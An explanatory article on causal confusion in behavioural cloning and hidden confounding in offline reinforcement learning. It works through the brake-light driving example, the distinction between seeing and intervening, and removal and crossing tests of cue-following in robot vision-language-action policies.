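# Causal confusion in imitation learning and hidden confounding in offline reinforcement learning

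## What recorded behaviour shows, and what changes when a policy acts

A machine can learn to make decisions from records of decisions that people or other machines have already made, such as hours of human driving or a hospital's treatment histories. Imitation learning uses these records to copy whoever made the decisions, while offline reinforcement learning uses them to look for decisions that would have turned out better. In both cases, the records show what accompanied an action, which may not be what caused the action or what resulted from it. This can lead to two different failures. In causal confusion, a system trained to drive, for example, relies on a cue that merely accompanied the human driver's actions, and it fails once it has to drive for itself. In hidden confounding, an unrecorded factor influenced both the decisions and their results, which distorts estimates of how good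 a decision is.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates causal confusion with an example of two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Model A receives a camera image of the windscreen and the dashboard. Model B has the same architecture and receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both models fit the driver's recorded actions well, but on the road model B drives well and model A does not, even though model A receives more information. The dashboard has a lamp that comes on when the driver brakes, and model A has learned to brake when the lamp is on, which reverses cause and effect.

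A rule can match recorded driving closely and still fail when it controls the car. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and ten stops, the driver brakes for 20 frames at each stop, and the lamp in each frame reflects the pedal one frame earlier. The rule "brake if and only if the lamp is lit" then differs from the driver's action twice per stop: in the first frame of braking, when the lamp is still dark, and in the first frame after release, when it is still lit. That makes 20 errors in 1,000 frames, or 98% accuracy. When the rule controls the car, the lamp starts dark, so the rule does not brake, the lamp stays dark, and the car misses all ten stops.

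### The vocabulary

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The expert is the person or system whose behaviour the policy should reproduce. Both networks in the example learned by behavioural cloning, which is plain supervised learning. For each recorded observation, training adjusts the policy to predict the action the expert took. A rollout is a run in which the learned policy chooses the actions.

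In offline reinforcement learning, each recorded step also includes a reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as learning a reward-maximising policy from a fixed dataset collected by an existing policy, called the behaviour policy. The behaviour policy need not be good, whereas cloning assumes an expert worth copying. The learner cannot try actions itself, so it never finds out what other actions would have done.

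Off-policy evaluation is the companion task of estimating, from the log alone, how well a different policy would have performed. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the example of traders, who may learn a strategy from past data but still need to backtest it before using it. "Offline" and "off-policy" are easy to confuse, but the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that many off-policy algorithms still collect new data while they learn, whereas offline algorithms get none.

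A policy's actions help determine its later inputs, whereas a photo classifier has no influence over which photo comes next. In the recordings, a pedestrian ahead and a dark lamp appear together for about one frame per stop, because the driver reacts. In model A's rollouts, they appear together until the collision. This difference between the inputs in a policy's training data and the inputs it receives when it acts is called covariate shift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces the shift to this feedback from decisions to later inputs. Researchers still dispute whether causal confusion is a causal problem at all or just covariate shift combined with limited data.

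### Seeing and doing

The notation p(y | x) means the probability of y among cases where x happened to occur, and p(y | do(x)) means the probability of y after someone sets x from outside. Setting x this way is called an intervention, and it cuts the link between x and whatever normally determines x.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a dice game to show how much observing a value can differ from setting it. Someone rolls two dice out of sight, and an observer learns only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so p(difference = 0 | sum = 2) = 1. If the scorekeeper instead announces a sum of 2 no matter what the dice show, the dice are unaffected and the difference is zero with its usual probability, so p(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) = 1/6.

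The brake-light car fits a diagram with three nodes: the pedestrian, the lamp, and the driver's braking at this moment. Arrows run from the pedestrian to the braking and from the pedestrian to the lamp, because the pedestrian made the driver brake a moment ago, which lit the lamp. No arrow runs from the lamp to the braking. In the made-up recording, the lamp is lit in 200 frames and the driver brakes in 190 of them, so p(brake | lamp lit) = 0.95. If we rewire the lamp so that it is always on, the driver still brakes for pedestrians in 200 of the 1,000 frames, so p(brake | do(lamp lit)) = 0.20. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal Machine Learning* that conditioning restricts attention to a sub-population (here, the 200 frames with a lit lamp), while an intervention concerns the whole population.

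De Haan and colleagues argue that to withstand covariate shift, a policy should model the expert's response to do(observation), which means relying only on the true causes of the expert's actions. They call an observed variable that does not affect those actions a nuisance variable. Here, "nuisance cue" means a nuisance variable that is still correlated with the expert's actions, as the lamp is.

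A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them move together even if neither affects the other. The pedestrian is a confounder of lamp and braking, and a camera can see pedestrians. Things get harder when the confounder is missing from the data. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give another driving example: road or weather conditions that nobody recorded may affect both a driver's decision to brake and the chance of an accident. The diagram again has three nodes. Call the road condition u, the braking decision a and the accident y. Arrows run from u to a, from u to y, and from a to y, and the log contains only a and y, along with some recorded context x such as the car's speed. Seeing and doing then come apart as follows:

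p(y | x, a) = Σᵤ p(y | x, a, u) · p(u | x, a)

p(y | x, do(a)) = Σᵤ p(y | x, a, u) · p(u | x)

Both lines average the same accident probabilities over the possible road conditions, but with different weights. The upper line weights each condition by how common it is among drivers who chose action a, and the lower line by how common it is among everyone in context x. If drivers brake more on ice, ice is overrepresented in the cases with braking. Ice also causes accidents by itself, so braking looks more dangerous in the log than it is. If the decision to brake depended only on x, the weights would be equal and there would be no bias. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the same pair of equations for expected reward and conclude that standard reinforcement-learning methods give biased estimates whenever the weights differ.

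Off-policy evaluation needs the lower line. In the setting that Liao and colleagues study, deployment replaces the historical way of choosing actions, which may have depended on u, with a policy that depends only on x. In this sense, deploying a policy is an intervention on the system that produced its training data.

### What observational data leave open

In general, recorded data cannot settle what interventions do, however much of it there is. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind the do notation, sorted questions into three layers: seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened if things had gone otherwise. In the paper with the dice game, Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that a lower layer almost never determines a higher one. Suppose a causal system, meaning a complete list of the mechanisms that produce the data, is drawn at random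 from all possible systems over a fixed set of variables. The probability is zero that complete knowledge of a lower layer will answer every question about a higher one, and this holds for any smooth way of making the draw. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because for every causal system there is another that generates exactly the same observational data but responds differently to some intervention.

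Their small example of such twins, a variation on one of Pearl's, uses two hidden coin flips, an action X and an outcome Y.

- In world 1, the first coin decides whether the agent acts and the second decides whether the outcome is good. The action has no effect.
- In world 2, the agent acts exactly when the two coins match, and the outcome is good when the first coin shows heads. The action would also rescue one kind of bad case, the one with tails on the first coin and heads on the second. But those coins do not match, so the agent never acts in that case and the rescue never appears in the log.

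Both worlds produce each of the four combinations of action and outcome a quarter of the time, so we can't use their logs to tell them apart, however much data we collect. If we force the agent to act every time, the outcome is good in 1/2 of cases in world 1 and in 3/4 of cases in world 2.

People sometimes read more into the theorem than it contains. Bareinboim and colleagues say themselves that it is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. It concerns data without assumptions. Once someone adds a defensible assumption, such as a diagram of which variables influence which, recordings can be enough to answer particular questions about interventions. The theorem also does not imply that every observational estimate is wrong (if the logged decisions came from a coin toss that affects nothing else, seeing and doing agree). And it does not stop a learner who may experiment from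 finding out what interventions do, since experiments supply data about doing. (Questions about what would have happened otherwise are another matter: by the same theorem, even complete experimental data almost never settle all of them.)

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, cite a result that observational data alone are enough to recover the whole causal model of a system with linear effects, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. It is hard to know whether a real system meets those conditions. Ibeling and Icard conclude that assumptions strong enough to justify causal inference cannot, even in principle, be verified statistically, although their formal result covers the step from experiments to counterfactuals, not the step from recordings to experiments. So someone judging a policy has to support a causal assumption partly with evidence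 from outside the log, such as knowledge of what the drivers could see.

### Two failures, and why held-out recordings miss both

The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) classifies the problem that de Haan and colleagues raised as spurious correlation without explicit hidden confounders. It distinguishes this from problems in which the expert had information that the learner lacks. The two kinds of problem have different remedies.

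| | Causal confusion | Hidden confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Question with the wrong answer | What made the expert act? | What did the action bring about? |
| The variable that matters | In the recordings, but the policy relies on another one | Missing from the log |
| Driving example | The policy watches the lamp instead of the pedestrian | Nobody logged the ice |
| What would help | Hiding the lamp | Recording the ice |

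The last row can mislead. Dropping an input can fix causal confusion, as it did for model B, but if the input influenced both the logged decisions and their outcomes, dropping it turns a recorded confounder into a hidden one.

Missing variables can harm imitation as well as value estimates. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a physician who chooses treatments using information the learner does not have. A clone can prescribe each treatment exactly as often as the physician does and still get worse results, because it does not match treatments to patients as the physician does. According to *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the standard decision-process models in offline reinforcement learning take the viewpoint of a learner who can intervene, so they generally assume there is no confounding. That assumption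 may not hold for data collected by passive observation.

Developers usually check a learned predictor by scoring it on held-out recordings, which are not used in training. This check fails for causal confusion because the same expert produced the held-out recordings, so the lamp also coincides with braking there. The check can even rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that brakes for pedestrians but gets 30 scattered frames in every 1,000 wrong scores 97%, one point below the lamp rule, yet it would stop for the pedestrians that the lamp rule runs into.

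De Haan and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in the video game Pong, where they displayed the previous action as a small symbol on the screen. The policy trained with the symbol had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the policy trained without it, but earned a lower reward when it played. The expert's previous action helps predict the next one as long as the expert is playing.

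With hidden confounding, the held-out part of the log comes from the same behaviour policy and the same unrecorded conditions as the training part. A model that predicts accidents there as well as possible has learned p(y | x, a), but the evaluation needs p(y | x, do(a)). In the two coin worlds, the logs follow the same distribution, so any score that depends only on the log has the same expected value in both, even though the true value of always acting differs by a quarter. Collecting more of the same data reduces sampling error but does not remove any bias from confounding.

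## Testing whether a cloned policy follows the wrong cue

Held-out recordings come from the same expert as the training data, so they usually contain the same misleading correlations. A developer who suspects causal confusion therefore has to change the policy's inputs or its situation and observe what it does. Researchers mostly use two tests. The removal test trains the same network with and without a suspect input, then compares the two versions on held-out data and in rollouts. The crossing test leaves the policy unchanged and puts it in situations where two things that always occurred together in training no longer do.

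### The removal test

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose an input that goes along with the expert's action but probably doesn't cause it, such as a dashboard lamp or a record of the previous action.
2. Train two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, one with the input and one without it. (Random noise in the empty slot keeps the networks the same size.)
3. Measure the error of both policies on held-out demonstrations.
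4. Let both policies act from the same starting situations, many times each, and compare reward, distance or success rate.

The sign of causal confusion is that the policy with the extra input has equal or lower held-out error but performs worse when it acts. Ordinary overfitting could explain worse results on both measures, and an input that improves both is probably worth keeping.

De Haan and colleagues ran this test on five simulated tasks in 2019. MountainCar is a car too weak to climb a hill without rocking back and forth, Hopper is a one-legged robot, and Pong, Enduro and UpNDown are Atari video games. In each task, they gave one policy the expert's previous action as an extra input and compared it with a policy that didn't get this input. For MountainCar and Hopper, where the input is a short list of numbers, the comparison policy got random noise in place of the previous action.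 For the games, a symbol on the image showed the previous action, and the comparison policy got the image without the symbol. They call the version with the previous action "confounded", although it hides nothing from the learner.

Every policy reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, and in Pong the confounded policy even had the lower held-out loss. As the number of demonstrations grew, policies trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's reward, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. Since more demonstrations sometimes closed the gap, the result of a removal test holds only for the amount of data used in that test.

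Checking which inputs correlate with the expert's action would not have exposed the problem. For MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues estimated the mutual information between each input and the action, which measures in bits how much knowing one reveals about the other. The previous action scored 0.654 bits, between the scores of the two inputs that caused the expert's action, 0.377 and 0.707.

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) found evidence in a more realistic setting, although they were not looking for causal confusion. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, they designed a driving policy for the video game Grand Theft Auto V that receives the front camera image and an overhead view of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. One design question was whether to draw the car's own recent path into the overhead view. They trained each version on 2.5 million frames of driving by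 the game's navigation system, then tested it at eight new locations, with ten runs of about ten minutes of game time at each. If the car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

| Overhead view | Recent path | Held-out perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
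| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

Wang and colleagues use "perplexity" to mean the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so lower is better and values below 1 are possible. Assuming natural logarithms, the policy with the path gave the expert's action a typical probability of 43%, compared with 37% for the policy without it. Although the policy with the path predicted the expert better, it drove about half as far between interventions.

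The runs varied a lot (2.94 ± 1.79 interventions against 1.30 ± 0.78), so one pair of rows would be weak evidence, but the reversal appears with both kinds of overhead view. Comparing rows is safer than quoting the absolute figures, because the columns don't convert into each other (1.30 interventions per 100 m would mean one every 77 m). Wang and colleagues also tried adding a coarse road map, which shortened the distance from 268.95 to 218.94 and slightly raised the held-out perplexity, from 0.989 to 1.010, so the map did not produce the reversal.

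Wang and colleagues attribute the result to cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data, while de Haan and colleagues classify it as causal confusion. The removal test can't distinguish between these explanations. For policies that take past observations as input, researchers can also check how well earlier actions predict the next one.

The same fault occurs when a system learns a reward from preferences between pairs of behaviours. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion". In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) learned rewards from simulated preferences on three robot tasks. These rewards ranked 93% to 98% of held-out pairs correctly, but policies trained on them succeeded in only 10%, 60% and 1% of attempts on the three tasks. Policies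 trained on the true reward succeeded in 83%, 99% and 97%.

### What the removal test can miss

In the lamp example, the policy's own actions break the link between the cue and the right action. Other cues stay reliable until something outside the policy changes. A removal test will miss the problem with these cues if its rollouts are all run in training conditions.

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) further trained π0, a vision-language-action model that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. The demonstrations showed a pen being put into a holder, all at a table height of 80 cm. They compared versions with and without the suspect input, the robot's reading of its own position, such as its joint angles and gripper location. At 80 cm, both versions succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts. At 72 cm, the version with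 the input succeeded in none of 30 attempts and the version without it in all 30. At 90 cm, the version with the input again had no successes, and the version without it had 17.

Zhao and colleagues then kept the input but shifted its value to compensate for the new table height, and success returned to 30 of 30 at both heights. This is stronger evidence than removing the input, because the policy and all its other inputs stayed the same. This test is worth running when a developer can edit the suspect input during a rollout.

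Removing an input can also take away information the policy needs, so a policy that gets worse after removal may just have too little visual information left. When Zhao and colleagues fitted cameras with a wider view, the version without the position reading improved from 17 to 29 successes out of 30 at 90 cm.

The test also requires a specific suspected cue that can be separated from the rest of the input. A developer can mask a lamp but can't mask the viewpoint, because every image has one. A network trained without the lamp may also rely on the speedometer instead. Both versions then have the same kind of fault, and comparing them shows no difference. Each additional suspect doubles the number of combinations of cues to mask, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical. De Haan and colleagues' remedy therefore searches among the combinations instead of testing each one.

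A useful variation is to remove an input that the policy should need. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model without instructions and tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. On the three parts of LIBERO where each scene has only one task, the model without instructions succeeded 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the time, against 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the full model. On the fourth part, where several tasks share a scene, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, against 97.4% for the full model. High scores on the first three parts are therefore poor evidence that a policy follows instructions.

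Training loss was also a poor guide. On two large sets of real robot recordings, the model without instructions reached an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. But in a simulator that looked different from the recordings, the model without instructions succeeded almost 0% of the time, while Lian and colleagues report a 55.2% success rate for the ordinary model.

### The crossing test

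Suppose task A always came with viewpoint A in training, and task B with viewpoint B. In the crossing test, the tester requests task B from viewpoint A and task A from viewpoint B. In each run, the policy may do the requested task, the task paired with that viewpoint in training, or neither. The tester should also run the original pairs to check that the policy can do both tasks.

This test is especially relevant for policies trained on large robot datasets, because these pool recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings. In simulation, they asked three such policies to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently went to pick up a coke can. The two tasks came from different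 sub-datasets.

Xing and colleagues reproduced the fault in a controlled experiment with a real robot arm and π0. In 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, the arm put a tissue bag on a plate. In another 20, filmed by the right camera, it put a snack bag on the plate. Both bags were on the table every time, so only the instruction and the viewpoint could indicate which one to take. When they swapped the viewpoints, π0 tended to ignore the instruction and pick the bag paired with that camera in the demonstrations.

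### How pooling ties a cue to a task

Xing and colleagues also calculate how strong such a link is. Let u be something that matters for the task, such as the position of an object, and v something that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. Write I(u, v) for their mutual information and H for entropy, which measures in bits how varied a single variable is. The normalised mutual information is

Ī(u, v) = 2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

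It is 0 if the two variables are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Now take two sub-datasets of equal size that have no positions and no viewpoints in common, and assume that position and viewpoint are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a recording belongs to and nothing else. With two equally likely sub-datasets, that is one bit, so I(u, v) = 1. The entropy of each variable over the whole collection is the average of its entropies within the two sub-datasets, plus the same one bit. If C is the sum of all four within-dataset entropies, then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and therefore

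Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4).

With one viewpoint and one position per sub-dataset, all four entropies are zero, so C = 0 and the result is 1. In this case, the position can be predicted exactly from the viewpoint. With two equally likely viewpoints and two equally likely positions per sub-dataset, each entropy is one bit, so C = 4 and the result is 0.5.

The halving can overstate the improvement, because the mutual information is still one bit and the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty. But a policy that relies on the viewpoint alone must now choose between two positions. It chooses wrongly half the time in training, which pushes it to learn where the object is.

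Sharing some viewpoints or positions between the sub-datasets reduces the mutual information. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound for this case, (4 − S)/(C + 4 − S). Here S measures overlap from 0 to 4 by adding up the fraction of each sub-dataset whose position also occurs in the other, and the same fractions for viewpoints. But the bound can fail when the shared values are more common in one sub-dataset than in the other. For example, suppose both contain the same two positions and the same two viewpoints, but one has position 1 and viewpoint 1 in 90% of cases each, and the other has position 2 and viewpoint 2 in 90% of cases each. Then S = 4 and the bound is 0, although the true value is 0.32. The sub-datasets therefore need to contain the shared values in similar proportions, not just have a few recordings in common.

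### Experiments on collecting data

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues built pairs of sub-datasets in LIBERO. The robot had to put a bowl on a red plate, and the tasks differed in where the bowl started. Each task had 200 demonstrations, and each sub-dataset had its own range of camera angles. They varied the width of these ranges, the distance between them, and the number of bowl positions per sub-dataset (one to five). They tested three models on viewpoints from one sub-dataset combined with bowl positions from the other.

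With narrow or widely separated camera ranges, the models relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded on crossed pairs. With wider or closer ranges, all three succeeded on some crossed pairs. More bowl positions helped the two models that take instructions, but did not reduce reliance on the viewpoint in Diffusion Policy, which takes only images. Xing and colleagues chose the camera ranges to capture the point where behaviour changes, so the experiments show the direction of the effect but not how much variety a different robot would need.

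More variety can even hurt performance. In one experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, dropped to zero on crossed pairs of task and viewpoint.

Based on these results, they recommend collecting data so that objects and viewpoints vary independently within each sub-dataset. Across sub-datasets, they recommend making the most important factors overlap and keeping the less important ones constant. If sub-datasets have to differ, it is better for them to differ in factors that matter for the task. Open X-Embodiment is far from meeting these recommendations, since only 165 of its 182,158 tasks overlap between sub-datasets.

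In the experiment with the two bags, Xing and colleagues made the policy rely less on viewpoint by adding a small amount of data: demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Human raters scored each crossed run 1 if the policy clearly followed the viewpoint, 0.5 if it was unclear and 0 if the policy tried to follow the instruction. The average score fell from 0.6 to 0, and the success rate rose from 20% to 75%. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera's viewpoint helped less, giving a score of 0.15 and a success rate of 55%. These figures are rough because each condition had only ten runs.

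In another experiment, where each fruit had its own camera and background, Xing and colleagues edited the recordings to swap the fruits between scenes. The score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, but a similar edit in simulation lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.68.

### Interpreting a crossing test

A policy can fail a crossed run without following the cue. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the LIBERO viewpoint experiment with more models and counted the two outcomes separately. They recorded a run as following the viewpoint if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position. At the largest difference between viewpoints, the averages over three training runs were as follows.

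| Model | Success on training pairs | Success on crossed pairs | Crossed runs that followed the viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

SmolVLA failed 90% of the crossed runs but never went for the position that matched the viewpoint. A tester who recorded only whether each run succeeded would have concluded that it had much the same problem as π0. All four models learned from the same demonstrations, so the fault depends on the model as well as the data. SmolVLA-V1 differs from SmolVLA only in its underlying vision-language model.

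In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) turned the crossing test into a benchmark of 50 tasks that pair familiar LIBERO scenes with new instructions. π0.5, the successor to π0, carried out the new instruction 13.2% of the time and the scene's old training task 60.9% of the time. For another model, OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. To measure the familiar object's effect, Fang and colleagues removed it from one group of scenes, and average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%. The object had therefore been causing some of the failures, but the policies still failed most of the time without it, probably in part because some of the new tasks were too hard for them.

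The result of a single crossing may also have more than one explanation. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction the same. Five of the six models reached almost exclusively for the place where the requested object had been in training. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the requested object in its new place in 42 of 200 runs. A policy might go to the old place because the scene looks familiar or because it has learned to connect the object's name with that place. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, still went to the place for the scene's original task. π0 and its relatives mostly went to the place where the newly requested object had been in training, so the instruction did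 influence them, but through a memorised location.

In two of the five tasks, the moved object had landed in a spot used in another training task, so a policy could reach it by repeating the motion it had learned for that task. Excluding those cases reduces the number of successes from 42 to 29.

The wrong cue can be a word in the instruction. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test of the robot model GR00T-N1.6 with instructions that identified an object by position (top or bottom) or by colour (red or blue). In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement. After the testers rearranged the objects, the model followed position instructions 100% of the time and colour instructions 5% of the time. Averaging the two results would hide this specific fault and make the policy look mediocre overall.

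Crossed rollouts take a lot of time on a real robot, and Gerigk and colleagues propose a cheaper measure that needs none. It takes the first image of a recording, swaps the instruction, and looks at the network's internal activity in the last layer before it outputs an action. Let h be that activity, c_task the average activity for the training pair with the same task, and c_cue the average for the training pair with the same cue. The action margin is

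m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

A positive margin means that the network's activity is closer to what the cue would normally produce. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, ranking by margin gave nearly the same order as ranking by how often the policy followed the viewpoint (a rank correlation of 0.83). The margin has been tested only with two tasks at a time, so it is better for deciding which models to test first than for replacing rollouts.

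A policy that ignores one cue in crossed runs may still follow another. SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint in Gerigk and colleagues' simulation, but the SmolVLA policy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment followed the scene. On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues trained SmolVLA to place a cup on the left or the right, with the cup's colour always matching the side. It never followed the colour in crossed runs. When they retrained it with a blue towel in the background of all the left-hand demonstrations, it followed the combined cue of colour and towel in 27.5% of crossed runs.

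## Working out the cause: wrong cue, thin data or missing information

A removal test or a crossing test can show that a policy follows the wrong cue, but not why it learned to. The demonstrations may contain too few moments when the cue and the right action disagree, the network may be unable to represent what the expert does, or the expert may have used information that the recordings lack. More demonstrations help with thin data, but they don't supply a missing variable. Researchers disagree about which of these faults explains causal confusion. Their arguments can help with diagnosis because they depend on conditions that a developer can partly check.

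### Does a policy need the causal graph?

De Haan and colleagues trace the problem to the previous time step. The previous observation and action together influence every variable in the current observation, including the pedestrian and the lamp, so the lamp can correlate with the expert's braking without causing it. They therefore call the previous observation and action a confounder. Once the policy is in control, its own actions shape this confounder, and the correlation changes.

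To withstand this change, they want a policy to match the expert's p(A | do(X)). They prove that such a policy must have the right causal graph, meaning the right arrows from the variables in X to A. If someone sets X from outside, a variable in X is independent of A exactly when it has no arrow to A, so two models that respond identically to every intervention have the same arrows.

De Haan and colleagues call their assumptions mild. They assume that the expert and the learner both fit the graph just described, so only the arrows from X to A are in question. They also assume that the models are "faithful", which means that the graph accounts for every independence in the distribution and every arrow has an effect. The most demanding assumption is that the learner matches the expert's response to every possible observation, including those that never occur in the recordings.

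Responding correctly therefore requires the right causal graph, but that isn't sufficient, because a policy that bases its braking only on the pedestrian can still brake too late. The proof also doesn't show whether ordinary behavioral cloning can learn p(A | do(X)) from recordings, which is the point in dispute.

### The objection that nothing is hidden

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues object that Z is fully observed. Confounding between X and A means that p(A | X) differs from p(A | do(X)), but they found no such difference in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. They argue that cloning recovers the expert's policy given unlimited data, full support (every relevant situation occurs in the recordings) and a policy class that contains the expert's policy. The objection also applies to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*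 (2020), which treats copycat behaviour as a specific form of causal confusion.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) supports the objection. It proves that cloning matches the expert's performance if the learner receives every input the expert used and no hidden variable influences both the action and another variable in the system.

Spencer and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is covariate shift driven by feedback. A cloned policy always has some error. If it relies on its own past actions, that error occurs in situations that its mistakes then make common. In their example, a car that brakes by mistake at a yellow light keeps braking because its last action was to brake.

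The brake-light recording can be used to test both arguments. Its 1,000 frames fall into four groups:

| | Lamp dark | Lamp lit |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | 10 frames, driver brakes | 190 frames, driver brakes |
| No pedestrian | 790 frames, driver does not brake | 10 frames, driver does not brake |

Seeing and doing differ when the lamp is considered alone (0.95 against 0.20), but the policy also sees the pedestrian. When a pedestrian is ahead, the driver brakes whether the lamp is lit or dark, and would do the same if someone had rewired the lamp. Seeing and doing therefore agree given the whole observation, and Spencer and colleagues are right that no confounding remains. A policy based on the pedestrian makes no errors, while the lamp rule makes 20, so with enough data, cloning learns to use the pedestrian without any causal analysis.

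However, this preference depends on only 20 frames. Suppose a developer keeps every tenth frame to save storage. The two telltale frames of each stop are 20 frames apart, so the developer keeps both or neither. If the stops begin at random times, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of losing all 20 frames, and then both rules fit the remaining data perfectly. If the lamp responded to the pedal instantly, no recording of any length would contain telltale frames. Full support would fail, and only an intervention or outside knowledge of what the driver reacts to could show which rule is correct. De Haan and colleagues' advice to look for the true causes would then be right, even though no variable is hidden.

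"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" contains evidence for both the causal and the covariate-shift explanations. Its experiments included generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which compares the learner's rollouts with the demonstrations. Adding the previous action as an input did not significantly change GAIL's results, so GAIL avoided causal confusion without using a causal graph, as the covariate-shift account predicts. But on Hopper, GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to match what a search for the true causes achieved in tens of episodes.

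Statistics on the recordings can't replace that search. On MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gives about the action once Z is known. The two true causes scored 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the nuisance variable scored 0.027. All three scores are close to zero because the car's new state follows exactly from its previous state and action. A standard discovery algorithm would classify none of the three as a cause.

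### Where both sides agree

Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly unrecorded cause leads to poor performance even with unlimited data. An example from Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim shows that this can happen without feedback. Drones film a highway from above, so the recordings don't show the tail light of the car in front, which the driver uses to make decisions. In their made-up numbers, the driver always chooses correctly, but a perfect clone does so only half the time. The example involves only one decision, so errors can't affect later inputs.

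Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* that methods for handling covariate shift change the situations in which training measures the policy's error, but still treat the recorded p(action | observation) as correct. If a hidden variable distorts that probability, reweighting the data does not remove the distortion.

Choosing the right inputs doesn't eliminate covariate shift. Tagor and colleagues gave a cloned policy only the inputs that a causal diagram justified and tested it in simulated mazes with a hidden wind. It reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a maze that takes about 300 steps and 71.2% in one that takes about 700. With a humanoid robot, which needs more than 1,000 steps, it reached 30.8%, although a humanoid is also harder to control. In the 700-step maze, the policy followed the expert's path at first, then drifted into places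 the demonstrations didn't cover.

The brake light example counts as hidden confounding only if the learner can't see the road hazard. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* recasts the example as hidden confounding, with the hazard as the hidden variable. This fits a car whose sensors miss the hazard, but not model A, whose camera shows the pedestrian. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) agree with Spencer and colleagues and classify de Haan and colleagues' problem as covariate shift, not missing information.

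### How small errors grow

The standard error bounds appear in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. If a cloned policy π disagrees with the expert π* in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert encounters, then

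J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

In interactive imitation, an expert labels the situations that the learner encounters. If ε is the error in those situations, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Here u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is the number of wrong actions, u is 1.

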